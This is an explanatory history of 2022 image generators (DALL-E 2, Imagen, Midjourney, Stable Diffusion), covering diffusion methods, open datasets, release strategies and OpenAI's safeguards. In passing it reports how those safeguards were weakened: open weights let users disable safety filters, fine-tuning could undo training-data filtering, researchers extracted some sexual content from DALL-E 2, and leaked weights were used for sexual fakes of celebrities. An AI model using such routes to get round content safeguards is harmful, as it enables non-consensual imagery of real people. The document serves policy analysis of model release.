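# The 2022 race among image generators, from restricted access to open release

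## How image generators work, and which parts were public by early 2022

A text-to-image model is a program trained to produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In April 2022 the American company OpenAI showed one, DALL-E 2, but let only selected people use it because it feared misuse. Midjourney, a competing generator, opened to the public that summer. In August the start-up Stability AI and its academic partners published the weights of a third model, Stable Diffusion. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the code can run the model. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September, when more than 1.5 million people were using DALL-E, according to the company's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Some people used Stable Diffusion and altered versions of it to make sexual images of real people, including children, and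 developers, platforms and legislators have since tried various ways to stop them.

OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, a restricted model, about four months before anybody could download Stable Diffusion. The gap could be that short because most of what Stable Diffusion needed was already public when DALL-E 2 appeared.

### From noise to picture

DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both use a method called diffusion. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture, and a neural network estimates that noise. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021), the paper on an earlier OpenAI model of that name, describes adding the noise in a long chain of small steps, each of which fades the picture a little and adds a little noise. The picture is grainy early in the chain and pure noise by the end. To estimate the noise in a photograph of a dog that is half obscured by it, the network has to learn a good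 deal about what dogs look like, and the generator later draws on that knowledge.

The training objective fits on one line:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

$x_0$ is a clean training picture, and $t$ is a step number that the program draws at random from the chain. $\epsilon$ is the noise the program added, and $x_t$ is the picture at step $t$ with that noise in it. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy picture and the step number and returns an estimate of the noise. The double bars with the small 2 denote the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, over all the values in the picture. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many random choices of picture, noise and step. Training repeatedly adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss $L$.

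To generate an image, the program runs the chain backwards. It starts from pure static, uses the network to estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Nichol and colleagues used 150 of these steps for the base stage of the images in their paper. Each step requires a full pass through a large network, and one image took 15 seconds on an A100, a data-centre chip.

So far the result would be some plausible picture, and not the one the user asked for. The words come in through a text encoder, a second network that turns the prompt into lists of numbers. These feed into the layers of the denoising network, so that its estimate of the noise depends on the prompt as well as on the picture. A trick called classifier-free guidance then strengthens the effect. During part of GLIDE's training OpenAI replaced 20% of the captions with empty text, which left the network able to estimate noise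 both with a prompt and without one. At generation the program makes both estimates and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\emptyset) + s\cdot\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\emptyset)\right)$$

The caption is $c$, the empty caption is $\emptyset$, and $s$ is the guidance scale. The formula gives the ordinary prompted estimate when $s=1$, and an estimate three times as far from the unprompted one when $s=3$. A higher scale makes the pictures look better but vary less.

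Human judges preferred GLIDE's pictures to those of the first DALL-E, OpenAI's model of January 2021, 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% for fit to the caption. GLIDE had 3.5 billion parameters (individual weights) to DALL-E's 12 billion, and took about the same amount of computation to train. OpenAI had published GLIDE's method by December 2021, but was still withholding DALL-E's weights.

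### Why latent diffusion made generation cheap

Diffusion on full pictures takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) wrote that training the strongest such models took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, an older data-centre chip, and that producing 50,000 samples took about five days on one A100. They concluded that much of this computation was wasted, because most of the information in a digital image describes fine detail that people barely notice, and a network working on pixels has to process all of it at every step.

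Their remedy, published in December 2021, was to compress pictures first with an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks. The encoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from it. They trained the autoencoder once and then ran the whole diffusion process on latents. The objective stays the same except that a noisy latent $z_t$ replaces the noisy picture $x_t$. At the end, a single pass through the decoder produces the finished image.

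Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reduces the number of values used to represent an image by a factor of 48. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, or 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 in total. The autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values at each point, leaving 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384.

Compression cuts computing time by less than it cuts the number of values. In a test on filling in missing parts of pictures, Rombach and colleagues compared a pixel model with a latent model that had the same number of parameters and shrank each side by a factor of four. The latent model trained about three times as fast. It generated pictures nearly four times as fast at 256 by 256 pixels and about five times as fast at 512 by 512, and its pictures scored better. Factors between four and sixteen worked best. Shrinking each side by a factor of 32 threw away too much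 information for good results, while a factor of two left training slow.

The method sacrificed little quality. On a standard set of captions, the guided text-to-image version scored 12.63 on FID, a measure of the statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better), compared with 12.24 for GLIDE. The latent model had 1.45 billion parameters, compared with the 6 billion that Rombach and colleagues list for GLIDE.

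Users' hardware mattered more to the events of 2022 than any of these scores. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* gives the memory requirement as under 10 gigabytes on a consumer graphics card, with an image taking a few seconds. The published weights could therefore run on a gaming computer, whereas few people could have directly used weights that ran only in a data centre.

### What was already public

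OpenAI itself supplied the earliest part. In January 2021 it presented DALL-E together with CLIP, a model that judges how well a picture fits a piece of text. It kept DALL-E's weights and published CLIP's, on 5 January according to *Alien Dreams*, a blog history of the art scene that grew up around the release. (OpenAI's own later timeline has December 2020, and its entries for GLIDE and the DALL-E 2 paper also run about a month earlier than other sources.)

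CLIP measures how well an image and a piece of text match, but it cannot generate images. OpenAI trained its image encoder and text encoder to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. According to *CLIP*, the OpenAI post that introduced the model, it was given an image and had to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets belonged to it. OpenAI intended CLIP for research on image recognition and cautioned in its *Model Card* that it was not built for general deployment.

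Within a day, hobbyists had found that CLIP's score for how well a picture fits a phrase could also steer any existing image generator. The program makes a picture, scores it, adjusts it to improve the score, and repeats. Ryan Murdock released one such program, The Big Sleep, within a couple of weeks. Around April 2021, Murdock and Katherine Crowson swapped in a better generator called VQGAN, from researchers at Heidelberg University, and the combination became known as VQGAN+CLIP. It needs no training, only 400 rounds of adjustment for each picture, using two models that anyone could download (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *VQGAN-CLIP*).

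Crowson and colleagues also compared VQGAN+CLIP with other public image generators. Human raters scored the fit between prompt and picture at 4.6 out of 5 for VQGAN+CLIP, 3.3 for the better of two versions of GLIDE, and 2.7 for an independent imitation of DALL-E. The test covered only twelve prompts, which the researchers chose themselves, and it used the small GLIDE model that OpenAI had released, because OpenAI had refused them access to the full one. It also did not measure the realism of the pictures, which the researchers did not aim for. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, describe such pictures as having visual flaws that marked them as clearly synthetic, so VQGAN+CLIP was a poor way to fake a photograph, though it had a following as an art tool.

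Training a proper rival to DALL-E required data, and OpenAI had not released its own. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), CLIP's roughly 400 million image-text pairs were never released, and most replications therefore rely on data from LAION, a volunteer group that set out to fill this gap. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, took images and their descriptions from a public web crawl, used CLIP to score how well each pair matched, and dropped those below a threshold. In November 2021 they published links and captions for the remaining 400 million pairs. As a trial, they trained a small DALL-E imitation on 7.2 million of these pairs with a single consumer graphics card.

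LAION released a much larger collection, LAION-5B, on 31 March 2022, with computing help from Stability AI and others. Beaumont (2022) reports in *LAION-5B* that the same kind of filter had cut more than 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, 2.3 billion of them in English. Beaumont calls the data uncurated, recommends it only for research and advises against building finished products on it. The licence on the links and captions did not require users to follow this advice. LAION's classifier flagged 2.9% of the English pairs, about 67 million, as unsafe, and researchers later found child abuse images in the collection.

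OpenAI tried to release a useful version of GLIDE without its dangerous capabilities. Nichol and colleagues withheld the 3.5-billion-parameter model because they thought it would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes much easier to produce. They released a 300-million-parameter model instead, after removing pictures of people, some violent images and some hate symbols from its training data. They could not get the smaller model to produce recognizable humans.

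They also connected it to a public CLIP-guided program. The combination produced some recognizable facial expressions and hateful imagery, but the same program did about as well with a diffusion model that was already public. That test suggests the release added little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

The test could not cover new public data that arrived later. Beaumont mentions in passing that by the end of March 2022, a LAION volunteer named Clay Mullis had trained the small GLIDE further on part of the new collection, so that it could generate people again. Beaumont gives no measure of how good they looked. Still, the gap that OpenAI had deliberately left in the model's training lasted little more than three months after the weights were released.

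The last part was latent diffusion. Rombach and colleagues put code and trained models online with their paper. Their code page lists a 1.45-billion-parameter text-to-image model, trained on LAION-400M, as available in April 2022, the same month as DALL-E 2's preview.

| Date | Part | What the public received | Role in Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | CLIP | Weights and code, without the training data | Reads the prompt; also filtered the training data |
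| April 2021 | VQGAN+CLIP | Code | No direct role, though Crowson joined Stability AI |
| November 2021 | LAION-400M | Links and captions for 400 million images | Trained the predecessor model |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | Paper and a small filtered model | No weights; the same guidance method |
| December 2021 | Latent diffusion | Paper, code and trained models | The basic design |
| March 2022 | LAION-5B | Links and captions for 5.85 billion images | Training data |

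CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists the main components as a latent diffusion model (LDM), a fixed copy of the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, and the English part of LAION-5B. Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, who led the work on Stable Diffusion, had also written the VQGAN paper with Björn Ommer. On their laboratory's page, Rombach and colleagues use "LDM" and "Stable Diffusion" interchangeably. Some ideas came later than April. Stability AI credits insights from DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, and according to the model card, the choice of a fixed, ready-made text encoder came from the Imagen paper.

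Stable Diffusion thus used OpenAI's work both to process prompts and to select its training images. Holding back DALL-E 2 did not restrict access to that work. Building an image generator from the public parts still required a long training run on expensive hardware, which Stability AI provided in the summer of 2022.

### The range of ways to release a model

GLIDE's partial release shows that developers have options besides publishing a model or withholding it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release and classifies well-known systems by how their developers first released them.

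| Level | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | See chosen results, if anything | Everything | Google's Imagen |
| Staged | Use the system in portions, over weeks or months | The timetable, with time to study misuse between stages | OpenAI's text model GPT-2; Stable Diffusion |
| Hosted | Enter prompts and receive results | Filters, records of use, and the power to refuse or cut off a user | Midjourney; DALL-E 2 |
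| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own programs, sometimes train further | The same, plus limits on volume | OpenAI's text model GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Parts held back, such as training data; very little over use | Meta's text model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with data and training code as well | Next to nothing it can enforce | The text models GPT-J and BLOOM |

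A coarser division is enough for the history of the image generators. *Hosted access* means using a model on its developer's servers, where the developer can filter, log and refuse requests. The term covers both the hosted and API levels. A *restricted preview* is hosted access for people the developer has selected, which is how DALL-E 2 began. *Open release* means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. An *open equivalent* is an openly released model that does roughly what an earlier restricted one did.

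The developer's control drops most sharply along the scale when outsiders get copies of the weights. A company that hosts its model can tighten a filter in response to a problem it noticed the day before, or make the model private again. Once others have the weights, it can do neither. Restricting who may download them is a weak substitute because, as Solaiman points out, recipients can pass the files on. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

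For Solaiman, the main drawback of closed release is that it concentrates power in a few rich companies, which decide what the systems do and who may examine them. Crowson and colleagues complained that outsiders had only the word of OpenAI's employees for how well DALL-E and the full GLIDE performed, or even that they existed. Open weights allow audits that no hosted service permits. They also let users switch off a *safety filter*, a separate program that blocks prompts or finished images judged unacceptable, and Solaiman counts this among the drawbacks of the downloadable level.

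### Fine-tuning, and sexual fakes before 2022

Mullis modified GLIDE by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to give it a new subject, style or skill. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training because the model has already learned what pictures generally look like. Kamachee and colleagues note that by September 2022, a published technique could teach a model a particular subject from three to five reference images. The result is a model variant, either a full altered copy or a small add-on file that changes the original's output. A host decides whether its users may fine-tune a model, but the publisher of open weights cannot control whether people fine-tune them.

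Two kinds of abuse recur in this history. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or synthetic sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, made or shared without consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual imagery of children, including synthetic imagery where the law covers it.

Face swaps and fake nudes did not begin with diffusion models. For decades, people with skill and patience could paste a face onto another body in a photo editor such as Photoshop. In the 2010s, software using neural networks automated some of this work by swapping faces in photographs and video. Kamachee and colleagues write that "nudification" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude, became markedly easier to find from 2017 onward, partly because online communities devoted to synthetic sexual content built and shared open software.

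Photo editing could look convincing but took time and training. The neural networks of the period, mostly generative adversarial networks, were unstable and often produced images that viewers could easily tell from photographs. The tools were also narrow. A face-swapper needs an existing scene to put the face into, and a nudify program performs one operation on one photograph. None of these methods could take a sentence and produce a realistic new scene around a chosen person.

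Nichol and colleagues, who built GLIDE, wrote in December 2021 that releasing it without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing deepfakes. Rombach and colleagues, in the paper that reduced the computing power needed to generate images, acknowledged that manipulated images would become easier to create and that deepfakes hurt women disproportionately. They still published the code and trained models, hoping to open the technology to more people.

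## DALL-E 2's restricted preview, April to July 2022

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 with a research paper and a waiting list. The model produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, four times the resolution of the first DALL-E, and many of them looked like photographs. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* product page, evaluators preferred the new model to the first 88.8% of the time for photorealism and 71.7% of the time for fit to the caption.

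In December 2021, GLIDE had beaten the first DALL-E by almost the same margins as DALL-E 2 did. The two tests may have differed in their details, but the figures suggest that OpenAI had made much of the improvement months before DALL-E 2. Outsiders had seen little of it because they could use only a small, filtered version of GLIDE.

Alex Nichol, one of the researchers behind DALL-E 2, demonstrated it to a New York Times reporter for *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022). He asked for a teapot in the shape of an avocado and got ten different ones. He then had the model draw a teddy bear playing a trumpet underwater, erased the trumpet and asked for a guitar, which appeared between the bear's arms. Other requests went wrong. When he asked for the Eiffel Tower on the moon, the model put the moon in the sky above the tower.

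Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) looked for such failures more systematically during the preview. They wrote fourteen prompts, all deliberately much harder than the ones people were showing off online, and examined ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but no prompt produced ten.

OpenAI had both scientific and commercial reasons for building the model. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, told Fortune (2022) that DALL-E 2 was a step towards artificial general intelligence, a single program that matches or beats people at a wide range of tasks. He said such a program would need to connect words with images. Mira Murati, the head of research, told The New York Times "This is not a product" and said the preview would let OpenAI study the model and build in protections. The company still planned to offer it eventually to people such as graphic artists.

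### Who could use it

OpenAI capped the first group at 400 people, most of whom had some tie to the company. Half were its own employees, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. Another 165 were "company friends", such as board members, a few people at Microsoft, and friends of the staff. Ten were artists or other creative people, which leaves about 25 places for researchers. OpenAI later said the first group was 200 artists, researchers and trusted users, and the two figures agree if the later one leaves out employees.

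Preview users could use the images only for non-commercial purposes. This was stricter than OpenAI's policy for its text model, GPT-3, which it had opened to vetted businesses while scholars were still testing it for bias. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI's policy team conceded in 2021 that the company might take these steps in a different order for later models, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022).

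On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list and hoped to admit them faster as it learned more. The preview ended in July, when the company turned DALL-E 2 into a paid beta.

### What OpenAI removed from the training data

DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company altered this collection before training. Without these changes, the model would have learned to produce graphic or explicit images on request, and might sometimes have produced them for innocent prompts too.

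OpenAI trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to find graphic violence and sexual content. For each category, staff wrote down what should count and gathered a few hundred examples and counterexamples. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures that the current classifier had marked as violent or sexual, most of which were harmless. To catch more of what it missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different parts of the labelled data, noted which violent or sexual pictures they tended to miss, and searched the whole collection for similar ones, which people then labelled.

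The company set the final filter to remove nearly every image that broke its rules. The filter cut about 5% of the collection, and most of those images broke no rule. The company accepted this loss because it reasoned that teaching a model new things later by fine-tuning is much easier than making it forget something.

To test the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit and less graphic content when prompted for it, but it also produced fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered one drew men almost exclusively.

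OpenAI suspected two causes. The original pictures may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have had a bias of their own. A count of caption words pointed the same way: filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. (A later sentence in the post swaps the two figures, but the result for "a ceo" fits the first version.)

The remedy was to make some of the remaining pictures count for more in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. A third of what is left is dogs. If each dog picture then counts twice, the balance returns to half and half. OpenAI extended this idea to the whole collection with a weight for each picture $x$:

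$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\,|\,x)}{P(\text{filtered}\,|\,x)}$$

The probabilities come from another classifier, which OpenAI trained on equal numbers of pictures from the filtered and unfiltered collections to guess which collection a picture came from. If it gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and that picture counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak, because a more powerful one might have learned the original filter's exact rule instead of the broad kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out.

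With the weights in place, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original values. This is decent evidence that the method worked, but caption words are only a proxy for what a model draws, and OpenAI checked the effect on images with GLIDE, not DALL-E 2. The method also could not correct the bias in the original collection. According to Fawzi's newsletter on the launch, *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI's *Risks and Limitations*, published with the preview, reported that DALL-E 2 still drew mostly women for nurses and mostly men for CEOs. OpenAI later loosened the training filters for its next model, DALL-E 3, partly to reduce the bias against images of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

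OpenAI also cleaned the training data to prevent copying. Earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training images exactly, which could infringe copyright or expose someone's private photograph. OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts taken from the training captions and found a few hundred true copies, nearly all of them simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the data. It then removed near-duplicates from the whole dataset, almost a quarter of the images. OpenAI repeated the test with a model trained on the remaining images and found no copies. Human evaluators slightly preferred the new model's images.

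### Controls on the model and its users

In February 2022, two months before the launch, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model, which is known as red teaming. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told KQED, a California radio station, that the company had worked with universities and civil society groups on disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful images of children. The restricted preview was partly the testers' idea, since one of their main suggestions was to give the model only to trusted users at first.

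OpenAI also withheld the weights. This protected the other controls, including the cleaning of the training data, which fine-tuning could have undone. The research paper still described much of the method.

Filters on OpenAI's servers checked users' prompts and uploaded pictures, and blocked requests that seemed to break the rules. They were meant to catch requests for sexual, violent or hateful images that the cleaned training data had not already made difficult to produce. *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, an essay by Casper, Christoffersen and Yew from later in 2022, also lists a filter on finished images among the controls, as does a later study by Kamachee and colleagues.

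The prompt filter could be both too strict and too lenient. It blocked Nichol's request for "a pig with the head of a sheep", probably because an anti-bullying rule reacted to "pig" and "head" together. OpenAI also acknowledged in *Risks and Limitations* that harmlessly worded prompts could produce images suggestive of violence or nudity.

OpenAI limited the use of real people's faces in DALL-E 2 to prevent deepfakes and harassment. It used what it called advanced techniques, which it did not explain on the product page, to stop the model from producing photorealistic faces of real people, including public figures. It also asked early users not to share any photorealistic images that included faces. During the preview, it also began to reject uploads containing realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of celebrities and politicians. Because DALL-E 2 could edit photographs, uploading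 one was the most direct way to put a real person into a false scene.

The content policy banned violent, adult and political images, among other categories. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the political ban extended to ballot boxes, protests and any image that "may be used to influence the political process or to campaign." The model also put a watermark in the corner of each image, which could help viewers recognize it as synthetic.

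OpenAI monitored use with software and human reviewers, and closed accounts that broke the rules. Bans were somewhat effective because users had to register, particularly while anyone trying to return had to join a waiting list. By July, OpenAI also limited each account to 50 images a day.

Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could adjust most of these controls during the preview. By 18 May it had improved the text filters and tuned its detection of violations. It also introduced a technique that made results more varied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI applied the technique at the system level, and every user got it at once.

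### Whether the controls held

The only figures from the preview come from OpenAI. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* on 18 May that users had made more than 3 million images. OpenAI's systems or users had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations. Reviewers confirmed that about 30% of the flagged images were violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts behind them.

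Confirmed violations therefore made up less than about 0.015% of the downloaded or shared images. Even if users had downloaded or shared all 3 million images, there would have been fewer than about 1,500 flagged images and 450 confirmed violations. The actual numbers must have been lower, since users surely discarded many images, but Jang does not say how many they kept.

These low numbers are weak evidence of how the public would have behaved. OpenAI had chosen most of the users from among its own staff and acquaintances, who had little reason to abuse the model. The figures also leave out violations that nobody flagged. They don't show how many bad requests the filters stopped, so it is unclear whether the numbers were low because the filters worked or because users behaved well. On faces, Jang wrote only that OpenAI believed its request to early users had been effective in limiting harm.

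Better evidence comes from people who tried to get around the rules once more of the public had access. Casper and colleagues, who otherwise criticized OpenAI harshly, wrote in 2022 that its measures seemed to have been very successful at preventing offensive images. They knew of no clear case of DALL-E 2 producing particularly offensive content. They had seen Reddit posts from users who had tried to make pornography and failed, often losing their accounts. These anecdotes are limited evidence, because anyone who succeeded might have kept quiet.

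Three years later, Kamachee and colleagues called the safeguards imperfect, noting that researchers had since gotten some sexual content out of the model. They still knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale. Stephen Casper and Rui-Jie Yew worked on both publications, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

On this evidence, the controls mostly worked against the abuse that OpenAI worried about most. They overlapped, so a user who got past the prompt filter still faced a model trained on few explicit pictures, limits on real faces, and the risk of losing the account. The effects of filtering the training data would have lasted in a released model until somebody trained it further, but the other protections depended on OpenAI keeping the model's weights private. The controls did less about stereotypes, which OpenAI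 documented and which banning users could not fix.

### What the demonstration told other developers

OpenAI could control DALL-E 2, but the launch also showed other developers that such a model was possible and that people badly wanted to use one. OpenAI warned in *Risks and Limitations* that even if the preview did no direct harm, demonstrating the technology "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics", a passage that Vox quoted at the time.

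Casper and colleagues later accused OpenAI of ignoring this problem. They wrote that its report on risks contained nothing on imitators beyond a "cursory mention" that DALL-E 2 might accelerate both good and bad uses of image generation. Further on, they wrote that the report did not mention copying at all. Both claims go too far, because the passage about investment shows that OpenAI had recognized the mechanism that worried its critics, which is that a demonstration makes it easier to justify spending money on similar systems.

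The milder complaint, that OpenAI did not discuss imitators in any depth, is better supported. Fawzi lists six risks from the document (explicit content, bias, harassment, disinformation, economic effects and copyright), and imitation is not among them. The word "tactics" also suggests that OpenAI may have been thinking of propagandists as much as of rival laboratories. Withholding the weights prevented direct copying, but none of the company's controls applied to models others had trained.

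Competition was another reason for the launch. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out "because they were seeing that others were catching up". He also gave a safety reason, that a small trial reveals problems nobody can predict in the laboratory. The reporter doubted that this justified even a limited launch, because many of the problems were already known and the launch might push others to move faster.

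Boris Dayma, an independent researcher in Houston, had already built and released a simpler version of the first DALL-E by working from OpenAI's paper. When DALL-E 2 launched, The New York Times mentioned his version and warned that others might soon offer the same capabilities to almost anyone.

Casper and colleagues argued that publishing the details of how a model was trained cancels out any limit on access, and that merely knowing something can be done makes a copy easier to fund. The first argument fits Stable Diffusion poorly. Its basic design had been public since December 2021, and the LAION-5B dataset came out a week before DALL-E 2, so OpenAI's launch cannot have prompted either. The launch may well have affected how much money and urgency went into the training run that followed, but nobody has measured that effect.

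### Google publishes Imagen and Parti without access

Google was even more restrictive than OpenAI. It presented two text-to-image models, Imagen on 23 May 2022 and Parti on 22 June, and published a paper and selected images for each. It reported that human evaluators preferred Imagen's images to DALL-E 2's, but it released no weights and let nobody outside the company try either model.

Google gave several reasons for holding back Imagen. People could use such a model to harass others or spread misinformation. Google had filtered part of the training data for pornography and toxic language, but had also used LAION-400M, which it acknowledged contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Imagen's text encoder was also trained on uncurated web text. In Google's early tests, Imagen tended to show people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes,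 and its images of people were less convincing than its other images. The company said it would look for a way to let outsiders examine the model without opening it to everyone.

Parti, which had 20 billion parameters, instead built up a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. Google said it would not release Parti's models, code or data without further safeguards, again citing biased training data and convincing fakes among its reasons. It watermarked the pictures it published.

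This policy prevented almost all public misuse of the two models, more reliably than OpenAI's filters could. But it had drawbacks that OpenAI's preview at least partly avoided. Google learned nothing from outside users about how people would try to abuse its models, and independent researchers could not test them as Marcus, Davis and Aaronson had tested DALL-E 2. The policy also did not stop the ideas from spreading, since Stable Diffusion's developers could borrow from the Imagen paper without access to the model.

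## Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and the end of the waiting list, July to September 2022

At the start of July 2022, most people who wanted a good picture from a prompt had to wait for an invitation. OpenAI had said in May that it would admit up to 1,000 people a week to DALL-E 2, and Midjourney also had a waiting list. DALL-E mini, Boris Dayma's simpler imitation of the first DALL-E, was free and open to everyone, but the davidyat.es post *stable diffusion* (2022) describes it as too simple for much more than jokes on social media. By the end of September, DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were open to everyone on their developers' servers, and Stable Diffusion could run on a home computer with a reasonably powerful graphics card.

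### Midjourney opens a hosted service

Midjourney worked through Discord, a chat application. Users typed a prompt into a shared channel and got back four small pictures, which they could enlarge or vary. Midjourney published no weights, and according to Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E*, it had not disclosed its training data or methods either. In July it opened access only to a hosted model, so it could still filter prompts and remove users.

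Accounts differ on when Midjourney opened to the public. PCWorld's *Midjourney's AI art goes live for everyone* reports that the service opened for 24 hours on 18 July and fully at some later point. Vice describes the same 24-hour trial, which David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, announced on a Monday night, and reports that a fully open beta followed on the Wednesday. But Vice places both in the week before its article, which also mentions that OpenAI was still planning to charge for DALL-E 2 and had been asking testers about prices. OpenAI published its prices on Wednesday 20 July. Unless the reporter had missed that news, the trial began no later than Monday 11 July and the open beta no later than 13 July. On those dates, the often-cited 12 July falls within the trial.

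The later reports probably describe a second announcement. Holz told testers by email on a Tuesday that the beta was "now open to everyone". The Decoder's *Midjourney* reported an open beta, with a new third version of the model, in the week after OpenAI's price announcement, so that Tuesday was 26 July.

The first opening may also have been less complete than Vice suggests. On 21 July, Schultz (2022) wrote in *A.I.-Generated Art* that Midjourney had announced an open beta, but that he had got in by invitation after several weeks on the waiting list, which he believed was still long. The safest conclusion is that Midjourney opened to the public in mid-July and that by 26 July nobody needed an invitation.

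New Midjourney users got about 25 free prompts, then paid $10 a month for 200 prompts or $30 for unlimited use. The rules banned adult content, gore and offensive images of public figures, but Vice found few explicit protections apart from automatic blocking of certain keywords. Its reporter easily generated a picture of the footballer Megan Rapinoe piloting a giant robot, whereas OpenAI rejected attempts to create celebrity likenesses.

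### OpenAI's paid beta

On 20 July OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from its waiting list over the following weeks. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 a month after that, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit covered one prompt, which returned four images. Once the free credits ran out, a prompt cost about 13 cents, compared with 5 cents on Midjourney's cheaper plan.

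OpenAI also gave users full rights to sell their images, including those they had made during the preview, when it had allowed only non-commercial use. It kept its ban on uploading realistic faces.

Some users were unhappy with the prices. Schultz quotes one who needed 10 to 20 attempts to get close to the concept art he wanted. At OpenAI's rate, that comes to between $1.30 and $2.60 for each usable picture, which is little for a professional but adds up for somebody playing around. The same user called DALL-E 2 a toy and predicted that hobbyists would leave for cheaper, more open tools, either existing or upcoming. Several others in the discussion said they were moving to Midjourney.

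### Stable Diffusion's launch

Stable Diffusion, the most open of these tools, was already in testing by early August. Patrick Esser, by then at the video-editing company Runway, and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led its development, building on their earlier latent diffusion model. LAION supplied the training data, and EleutherAI, a collective known for its open language models, supported the project. Stability AI, the start-up of former hedge-fund analyst Emad Mostaque, provided the computing power and a team of its own.

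Stable Diffusion's testers joined in waves through a Discord server, much as Midjourney's had. Stability AI counted more than 10,000 of them, making 1.7 million images a day.

On 10 August Stability AI and its partners began giving the weights to researchers who asked for them, through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The company said that a public release would follow soon. Somebody did not wait. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* records that the model leaked on the message board 4chan before its release, where users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it, and dates the incident to 17 August. (Solaiman's figure of 12 days between the first hosted release and the leak would then put the start of testing at about 5 August. Testers were posting results on Twitter by the 7th.)

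The leak made the model public about five days early. It hardly changed the outcome, because Stability AI planned to publish the weights anyway. But it reflects poorly on the practice of sharing weights only with approved researchers, since the restriction lasted only a week.

By 21 August people could also use the model through DreamStudio, Stability AI's website, where roughly 1,000 prompts cost just under $12. The public release followed on 22 August, and anyone could then download the code and weights. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022), a note published the same day, confirms the date. The public version, 1.4, had received slightly more training than the one the researchers got.

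Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gives the memory requirement as 6.9 gigabytes on the graphics card, down from the "under 10" the company had quoted to researchers. Stability AI recommended Nvidia cards and promised versions for other chips, but users did not wait for them. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, links to instructions for running the model on Apple's M1 computers that appeared within a week. The model was about 4.2 gigabytes, small enough to copy and share easily.

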